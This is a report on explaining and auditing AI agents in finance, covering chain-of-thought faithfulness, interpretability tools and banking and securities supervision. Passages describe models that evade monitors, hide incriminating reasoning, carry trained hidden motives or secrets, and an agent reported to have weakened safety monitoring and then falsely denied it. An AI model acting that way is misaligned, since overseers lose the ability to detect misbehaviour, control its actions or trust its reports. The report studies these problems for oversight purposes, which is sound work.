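Whether a trace discloses an influence may also depend on the type of influence. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6 percent of cases but a helpful one in fewer than 2 percent. A trace may therefore be more likely to reveal an influence that looks suspicious than one that looks like useful information. A regulator may care about both, since a postcode can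 help predict who will repay a loan and still lead to discrimination.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined models that gave in to a user's mistaken opinion. The researchers labelled separately whether the trace and the final answer gave in, and the average gap between the two was 1.39 percentage points in single exchanges. A monitor who read those traces would usually have seen the same failure as in the answer. But this agreement does not show that the trace gave the real reason for the answer, because a trace could argue for the user's opinion without naming the user as the reason.

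### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from evidence such as its trace, and it can fall as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports lower monitorability than for earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's explanation that the model's trace now contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

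According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the finding that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and OpenAI saw no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. But a model that misbehaves less often can still be harder to catch when it does. OpenAI also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

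Forkast links the less legible traces to recurrent depth, a design in which a model repeats part of its computation internally before it writes the next token. More of the work can then happen without appearing in the text. Forkast also reports that "controllability", or how well a model follows instructions about its trace, rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in Astra. This could make it easier for a firm to instruct its agent to write traces that sound compliant.

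Saffarini's newest models did better on corruption tests than older ones, but Astra did worse than its predecessor on monitorability. Newer models are therefore not reliably more or less transparent, and results for one version may not apply to the next. A firm that relies on traces for compliance should run new tests when it replaces the model, even if the agent's decisions remain just as accurate.

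### From single questions to agents

Mehta, Young, Saffarini and METR tested models on separate questions or problems, but an agent's decision may depend on 20 steps, each with its own trace. If each trace had a 10 percent chance of omitting something important, and the omissions were independent, the chance that all 20 were complete would be 12 percent. The omissions would probably not be independent, because an agent that failed to mention a manager's opinion at the first step might leave it out at every later one.

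An omission at an early step can also affect the evidence used in later steps. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source text when they are inclined to override its content. In 65.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model argued that the source was wrong or misleading and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source while its trace discussed only the document's structure. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3 percent of its traces faithful. A credit agent that summarised an applicant's letter in this way could alter a fact at step two and refuse the loan at step nine, where the trace might accurately describe reasoning from the altered summary.

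An agent's trace is easier to check than that of a model that answers a single question, because the agent's tool calls leave evidence outside the trace. An investigator can compare the summary with the original letter, or check whether the agent opened the document it cites. These checks can expose a false statement about what the agent did, but not an influence that the trace omits. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports unfaithful traces in response to ordinary prompts with no planted influence, so removing suspicious text from an agent's inputs would not solve the problem.

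### Filing a trace as an explanation

When a firm files a trace that omits a factor, the omission is stronger evidence that the factor did not matter if the agent usually mentions the factor when it does. Suppose a career break influences 20 of a lender's 100 refusals, and the agent mentions it in 70 percent of those 20 cases and in none of the others. The career break would be missing from 86 traces and would have mattered in six of those cases, or 7 percent. If the agent mentioned it in only 25 percent of the cases where it mattered, it would be missing from 95 traces and would have mattered in 15 of those cases, or 16 percent. That is close to the 20 percent rate across all refusals, so the omission should hardly change what a regulator believes.

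A published average from other models and other hints can't supply this rate, so the lender would have to run a hint test on its own agent, using legally relevant factors. It could take 200 applications that the agent had approved, add a sentence about a career break to each and run them again. Chen and colleagues' correction would not work here because the only outcomes are approval and refusal, which leaves no third option to count. Instead, the lender could estimate chance switches by rerunning the unchanged applications.

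Suppose the agent refuses six of the unchanged applications and 46 of those with the added sentence. About 40 refusals would then be due to the career break. If ten traces mentioned it, the agent's faithfulness rate for this factor would be about 25 percent, and the lender should not use its traces as refusal notices. The lender would also have learned that the agent refuses some applicants because of a career break, which is the more serious finding and would be just as serious if all 40 traces had mentioned the break.

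## Looking at the model's internal computation

A lender can measure how often its agent's traces omit a career break, but that rate does not explain any particular refusal. Interpretability researchers look for the explanation in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a token. Any part of the prompt that influenced the decision must have affected the activations, whether or not the model wrote about it. Researchers can now explain parts of some decisions this way, but the careful methods are slow, and the methods that produce readable text also produce many false statements.

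### How an attribution graph works

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace the steps between a prompt and an output token. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the neurons' output using "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Their largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. They name a feature by reading passages in which it is active.

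For a given prompt, they substitute the features for the neurons and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram with features as points and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the points and explains about 80 percent of the behaviour that the full graph explained. The researchers then group related features by hand.

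The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change the features' activity in Haiku itself. For example, when Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that Haiku first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

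### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 shows two internal paths in Haiku. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a memorised rule that 6 plus 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its explanation was instead the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

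The interventions mostly support the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, Haiku output 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. When they suppressed the features for 9, it output 91, although by the same logic it should have output 92. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, and nothing made its descriptions match how it adds.

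The method can also expose a false reasoning trace. In another case, the researchers found that Haiku started from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone with only the trace could have mistaken this for an ordinary calculation.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Ameisen and colleagues report an approximation error of 21.7 percent for Haiku, so the features fail to reproduce roughly a fifth of the activity. The graph includes this missing activity as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling, almost all the nodes for the disguised text were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

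The original graphs also leave out how a model decides which earlier words to use (attention). Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B. The graph linked the answer to the text following the letter B but did not show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. A graph of a credit agent choosing between "approve" and "refuse" could likewise omit how the agent made its choice. Researchers have since extended the method to cover part of attention.

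One medical example is more encouraging. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor would find it useful to know that the pre-eclampsia features led to the first suggestion, and the intervention is evidence that this explanation is faithful. But this was a textbook case, and the researchers do not think their tools justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

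A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to validate it. A lender that refused 1,000 applicants a month would need at least 1,000 hours of specialist work and, at the same success rate, would still lack a satisfactory account of about 750 refusals. Each graph also explains the choice of only one token, and an agent may write thousands before it decides.

A graph that shows no problem is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method may well miss the computation that matters, so a trading firm could not use such a graph to prove that its agent had no manipulative purpose.

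### Training a model to explain itself

If models give false accounts because nobody trained them to give true ones, training might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer, and what the new answer was. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results. In a second experiment, the copy had to predict the effect of replacing some of the model's activations with those from a different sentence.

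The table gives the share of predictions that were completely correct.

| Model making the prediction | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's results | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Training made a large difference, and the copy predicted Qwen's behaviour better than a different model with the same training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. The findings are also a reason for optimism, because they suggest that poor self-explanation comes partly from how developers train models.

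The trained copy was still wrong about one hint in six, and the task was much simpler than reading a loan application. Someone also has to tell the copy which input to consider. A lender that already suspects the career break affected the decision can delete it and rerun the agent to get the actual result instead of a prediction. A trained explainer would be more useful when there are too many facts to test one by one. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

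### Asking questions about activations

An Activation Oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a plain-English question about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples and tested them on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, it was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. Training took fairly little compute, with 10 hours on an AI chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

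An oracle's answer can be hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucinations and vagueness among the problems. An oracle may also infer the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) points out that the answers come with no indication of how certain they are, and cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training. If a lender's oracle had a blind spot for parenthood, its failure to mention the career break would not be evidence that the model had ignored the break.

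### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

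FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers also checked individual descriptions. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activations suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

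In another case, closer to the work of a regulated agent, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492, but it reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. An action record would show the discrepancy but not its cause. The descriptions suggested that the model had already calculated 491 and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

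In a harder test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, without access to the data that had given the model that motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

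Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that the text the model had read contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. In one example from their own autoencoders, a passage gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis. An unsupported claim may still be right about the model, because the test compares claims with the text, not with the computation. The descriptions also contained real information, since another model using them alone could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

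More training may not solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They propose a different training method that limits the increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the training goal, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does, much as a case number identifies a file without describing its contents. They apply this argument to Anthropic's finding that models sometimes believe, without saying so, that they are being tested. The experiments show that something inside the model differs between tests and real use, but it could be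 a reaction to artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief. The same doubt would apply to a description of a trading agent as intending to mislead other traders.

### Using these methods in an investigation

All of these methods require access to activations, which a firm that rents its model normally lacks. The provider could run the methods, and Anthropic already uses autoencoders when it audits new models before release. A firm with an open model can use the autoencoders Anthropic has released for some models, or *circuit-tracer*, a public tool that produces attribution graphs for models that already have a trained set of features.

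A firm that adapts an open model to its own business may need to check whether an existing autoencoder still works on the adapted model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of four lightly adapted models. But *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders to models adapted to conceal a word, and the descriptions included that word at only 14 to 27 percent of positions. Training a new verbaliser for each adapted model would cost more than the audit.

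Long agent runs take much more computation to describe. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 40,000-token run would take 20 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An examiner could read a sample but might miss the important passage. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared less often in descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens than in what it wrote.

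Two examiners might also get different results. The verbaliser samples its words at random, and each autoencoder reads only one layer of the model. In the hidden-motive test, explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the central motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that their experiment on how a promised reward affected Opus 4.6's answers did not seem to work through the public version of the model. A regulator would therefore need the exact model, settings and layer to repeat an analysis.

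Almost anyone can read the descriptions, which is an advantage over attribution graphs but also a risk. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator may treat them as testimony, or take the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. Anthropic reads them for recurring themes rather than individual claims, and looks for independent evidence before fully trusting them.

Even a true description may concern something that did not affect the decision. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions can reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English. A credit agent might similarly infer an applicant's native language from a letter. A lender should want to know this because of the risk of discrimination, but it would still have to find out whether the information changed any decisions.

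The most promising use of these descriptions is to suggest which factors to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian and other languages. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it. This led researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A lender could similarly read descriptions from a sample of refusals. If a career break kept appearing, the lender could remove it from those applications and rerun them. The evidence for the refusal notice would come from the reruns, so it would not matter that many of the descriptions' other claims were false.

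## Financial supervisors' proposal to accept less explanation in return for safeguards

A bank can use reruns and interpretability tools to learn some of what influences its agent, but it often cannot say why the agent made a particular decision. Its supervisor could keep such systems away from important work, or accept a weaker explanation and require other safeguards. In a September 2025 paper for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend some of both. They want supervisors to adjust the rules on model risk management, the process by which a financial firm documents, tests, approves and monitors its models. The paper expresses their own views and does not bind any supervisor.

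### Why model risk rules imply explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mention explainability, but a bank could hardly follow the others if nobody understood its model. Under many of them, directors and senior managers are expected to understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them. The firm must document each model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and people who did not build the model must judge whether its design is sound. Under the 2011 US guidance, staff who used a model were supposed to question its assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense.

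These duties are manageable when the model is a scorecard. A validator can ask why two years in the same job earns an applicant 20 points, then check the answer against repayment records. A language model has no list of points to question, and its reasoning trace may not reflect how it reached its decision.

The guidelines are also strictest for the models least able to meet them. Firms rate each model's risk by the importance of its use, its complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs and its possible effects on customers. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles count a lack of explainability as a source of complexity. An opaque model used for important decisions therefore tends to get a high rating, which means more frequent and thorough checks, including those that are hard for an opaque model to pass.

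Using another company's model makes compliance harder still. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. The guidelines differ on what a firm should do about this. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on tests that change the inputs and on comparisons with other models, and Japan's principles allow validation based on the best available information. The UAE's central bank considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it, which seems to rule out most language models supplied by other companies.

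### The terms of the compromise

Under the compromise, a firm would use the risk ratings it already produces to set a standard of explanation for each use of AI. The standard would be higher where customers or regulators are likely to need reasons or where mistakes could have serious consequences. For important decisions, supervisors could require either a model that people can understand directly or several explanation techniques, since SHAP alone is unlikely to satisfy both a validator and a customer. The firm would explain in its validation reports how it had met the standard.

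A firm that wanted to use a complex model would then have to justify it against a simpler one by measuring how much better it performed in various scenarios with substantially different inputs. If a readable scorecard did just as well, the firm would have no good reason to use the complex model.

Some complex models would pass this comparison but still fail to meet the standard of explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let supervisors waive the standard if the model's performance was "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. They argue that banning such models could prevent banks and insurers from managing risks more effectively and serving customers better. In return, the firm would test the model's stability frequently, monitor its outputs and strengthen human oversight. It might also need circuit breakers, which automatically halt the model in extreme or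 unexpected situations. If a model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as it found a relevant flaw.

The waiver would cover only models whose "explainability gap is limited", a phrase the paper does not define. A neural network that scores loans from 50 numerical inputs might qualify, because SHAP can partly explain its scores, but an agent built on a language model probably would not. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that firms do not know how the underlying language models were trained and that this may restrict them to low-risk activities.

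### A search assistant and a credit-limit agent

Suppose a bank gives its staff an assistant that answers questions by searching its internal policies. A wrong answer about travel expenses does little harm, so the standard of explanation can be low. A link to the relevant passage would let the employee check the answer, and the bank could test the assistant on a few hundred questions with known answers. The bank would not need a waiver. But if loan officers began asking the assistant whether applicants qualified for credit, and followed its answers, the bank would have to raise the assistant's risk rating even though the software was the same.

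Suppose the bank wants an agent to set credit card limits after reading customers' account histories and messages. It tries the agent on 10,000 customers and a scorecard on 10,000 similar ones. Within a year, 300 of the scorecard's customers default, compared with 240 of the agent's. If the two systems were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 customers in each group and the same default rates (30 defaults against 24), that figure would be about 40 percent. The bank would also have to compare how much each system lent, because an agent can reduce defaults by giving everyone a lower limit.

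If the supervisor granted a waiver, the safeguards might look like this:

| Safeguard | What the bank could do | A fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Stability tests | Rerun the same 500 files every week | A provider's update that changes many limits |
| Output monitoring | Compare limits and missed payments with the scorecard's | Limits that drift upwards over several months |
| Human oversight | Have an officer approve any limit above $15,000 | A high limit based on a misread income |
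| Circuit breaker | Return all decisions to the scorecard if the average new limit moves by 10 percent in a day | A sudden error that affects many customers |

The scorecard would still be useful if it did worse in the comparison, because the bank could use it whenever it had to stop the agent.

A waiver from a banking supervisor would not remove the bank's duties to its customers. If the agent refused a US customer's request for a higher credit limit, Regulation B would still entitle the customer to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, even if the agent had a low default rate. The bank would therefore still need much of the explanation that its supervisor had agreed to do without.

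The bank could avoid this problem by giving the agent a smaller role. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' suggestion that firms could use complex AI only to challenge or fine-tune traditional models. The scorecard would set the limits, and the agent would flag customers whose limits looked wrong. An officer could then look for a reason the bank could state.

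### Limiting the effect on capital

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat capital calculations separately. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Some banks calculate the required amount partly with their own models, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to do this for credit risk. A lower estimate of risk lets a bank hold less capital, so the bank has a reason to prefer a model that underestimates risk, and the underestimate is harder to spot if the model is opaque.

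Here the paper suggests allowing well-performing complex models only for certain risks and loans, or applying a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, the floor prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard formulas. Suppose the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's own model gives €60 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank would need €4.8 billion of capital according to its model, but the floor raises this to €5.8 billion. If supervisors set a floor of 85 percent for opaque models, the bank would need €6.8 billion.

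Like a hard block on a trading order, the floor limits the damage from a mistake without anyone having to find its cause. It also reduces the benefit when the model is right. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that drawback because they think a complete ban would remove banks' incentive to develop better models for managing risk.

### Rare losses, discrimination and incentives

The waiver depends on proof of better performance, which is hard to obtain for rare events. A bank might have records of a million cardholders from years without a severe recession. Those records would show how the agent performs in good conditions, but records of another million cardholders from the same years would add little about a recession, because unemployment was low throughout that period.

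Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly answer this objection by asking for comparisons in very different scenarios. The bank could give the agent invented files for customers who have lost their jobs and see whether it lowers their limits. That would test the agent's behaviour but not show which of those customers would have repaid. Circuit breakers help more with sudden faults than with slow losses. A customer who receives an excessive limit in January may not miss a payment until the summer, and by then the agent could have made the same mistake thousands of times.

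Discrimination is a more serious problem for the waiver because every safeguard in the table could miss it. Suppose the agent normally sets limits of $5,000 but gives $3,000 to customers who mention a career break after having a child. If 1,000 of 50,000 customers mention one, the average limit falls by only $40, or 0.8 percent, far too little to trigger the circuit breaker. The agent would pass the stability tests because it would give these customers the lower limit every time. The officer, who sees only limits above $15,000, would never review their files.

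The paper lists preventing discriminatory decisions among the reasons for explainability, and it calls for firms to give customers simple explanations and ways to complain. A supervisor who followed this advice might refuse the credit-limit agent a waiver. If the supervisor grants one, the bank should at least rerun files with facts such as the career break removed. Comparing limits for men and women would also help, but US lenders are generally not allowed to ask credit card applicants about their sex, so the bank might lack the data.

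A waiver could also weaken the incentive to build understandable models, because a bank that can make up for a poor explanation with strong results may spend its money on improving the results. Rudin argues that readable models are often just as accurate. If so, the bank might give up on a readable model that would have done equally well with more work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute hold a similar view, that complex models do not necessarily predict better.

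The supervisors would require a comparison with a simpler model. But the bank that wants the waiver would normally build both models, and it would benefit if the simple one did badly. A supervisor could reduce this conflict of interest by having an independent team build the simple model with the same data and a comparable budget. The waiver should also end when the provider replaces the underlying language model, because the evidence of better performance would be about the old one.

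### The 2026 US guidance

On 17 April 2026, the main US banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks) replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison of the two texts, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new one defines "model" more narrowly and gives far fewer detailed instructions. For example, banks no longer have to review every model at least once a year. The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

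For conventional models, the new guidance moves some way towards the BIS paper's position. When validators find it impractical to evaluate a model's theory, the agencies suggest using "interpretability measures" or comparing the model with others. A bank could therefore rely on comparisons without a formal waiver or the safeguards that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would attach to one.

The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk management, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change. The BIS paper had used the 2021 edition as an example of good practice because that edition included the question of whether a model's explainability was appropriate for its use.

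The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, describing both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not cover a language-model agent that sets credit limits. If a bank uses a language model only to extract income and debts from documents, and a statistical scorecard makes the decision, the guidance probably covers the scorecard but not the extraction.

Banks still have duties for the excluded systems. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls. They can also act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applies. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the agencies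 for leaving bankers to work out the rest. Another in the same publication, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes the exclusion to the speed of change and argues that banks must still govern these tools.

The OCC bulletin promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but the agencies had apparently not published it by early December. US regulators had already begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations by June (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026), and the umbrella group for state bank supervisors has published questions and risk tiers for its examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens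 the financial system*, 2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI, adopted in an executive order this autumn, and it covers ordinary systems already in use. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, and credit decisions are among its examples. It creates no new requirements for banks, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) emphasises.

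The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. It says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, the credit-limit agent would be much riskier than the search assistant, even if both ran on the same language model.

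Explainability has a smaller role in the OCC's framework than in the BIS paper. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists it as one of several factors in a system's risk rating, along with the agent's autonomy and whether the bank can reverse its decisions. An agent whose decisions are hard to explain might therefore need closer supervision but could still be acceptable.

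The framework is also relevant to the objections to a waiver. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank that followed this suggestion would look for individual customers with absurd limits as well as changes in the average. The framework also recognises that an opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law, but does not change the bank's legal obligations.

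### Securities supervisors and records

Securities regulators have taken a similarly flexible approach. In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*. The tools are non-binding, and national supervisors can use whichever ones suit their own rules. Regulation Tomorrow explains that the toolkit covers every type of AI system, including agents, from development to retirement. Unlike the US banking agencies, IOSCO therefore included agentic AI without waiting for the technology to stabilize.

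The toolkit identifies areas that may need attention, offers supervisors sample questions to ask firms, and suggests indicators for tracking the use of AI. Its more detailed tools cover governance, outside providers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. On records, XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) mentions inventories of AI systems, logs of the outcomes they generate, and the explainability of their logic.

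A firm that uses a language-model agent could supply the inventory and the logs much more easily than an explanation of the agent's logic. IOSCO is reviewing firms' governance, disclosure and record-keeping practices and invited survey responses until 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

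## Keeping records that do not depend on the agent's own account

The logs that IOSCO mentions are most useful if the agent doesn't write them. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. A firm can guard against false accounts by recording the agent's actions with separate software, rerunning decisions with one fact changed, checking the reasoning trace against other evidence, or using readable code to make the final decision.

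Suppose a lender's agent refuses an application for a $12,000 loan. The applicant's bank statements include two $60 payments to a debt adviser, and the applicant suspects that these payments hurt the application.

### What the action record contains

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe software that intercepts an agent's tool calls and records each action. A record has eight parts:

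- the action the model proposed;
- the verdict of any automatic check, with the version of the rules it applied;
- any human approval, including what the approver saw;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the documents and earlier results the agent had used;
- the versions of the software;
- any other agent that requested the action.

Some designs also include the language model's version, as in the sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026). The table combines the main entries for the refused loan.

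| Field | Entry for application 48213 |
|---|---|
| Result | Refusal, 12 November 2026 |
| Inputs | Application form, three months of bank statements, employer's letter |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, version 7.2, section 4 |
| Model and settings | Provider's model name and release, reasoning effort "high" |
| Prompt | Underwriting instructions, version 31 |
| Tool calls | 14:05:58, credit report (score 688); 14:06:10, affordability calculator (repayments at 34 percent of income); 14:06:29, proposal to refuse |
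| Limits in force | Rule set 12: the agent may approve up to $15,000, but an officer must confirm any refusal |
| Automatic check | Passed the proposal to an officer |
| Approval | Officer 117 opened a one-page summary at 14:18:41 and confirmed the refusal at 14:19:02 |
| Effect | Refusal notice to the applicant at 14:20:11 |
| Link to earlier records | Fingerprint of the previous record |

An examiner can see from the record that the agent used the current lending policy and stayed within its limits. The record also shows that the officer spent 21 seconds on the case and never opened the bank statements, so the officer's signature is weak evidence of human review. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight.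 However, the record can't show whether the applicant's suspicion about the payments to the debt adviser is correct.

The lender also needs a history of the system. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which model, prompt and settings were live that day, and who authorised any emergency changes. These details are often spread across configuration files, software logs and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording each approval or waiver as an event in the same log, along with its reasons. If complaints rose after version 31 of the prompt went live, the lender could use the log to find out what had changed and who had approved it.

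### Protecting the record

A firm under investigation might want to edit its log. Bindschaedler and colleagues make such edits detectable with hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from the contents of a record. Changing a single character in the record produces a different hash. Each record also contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits an old record, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

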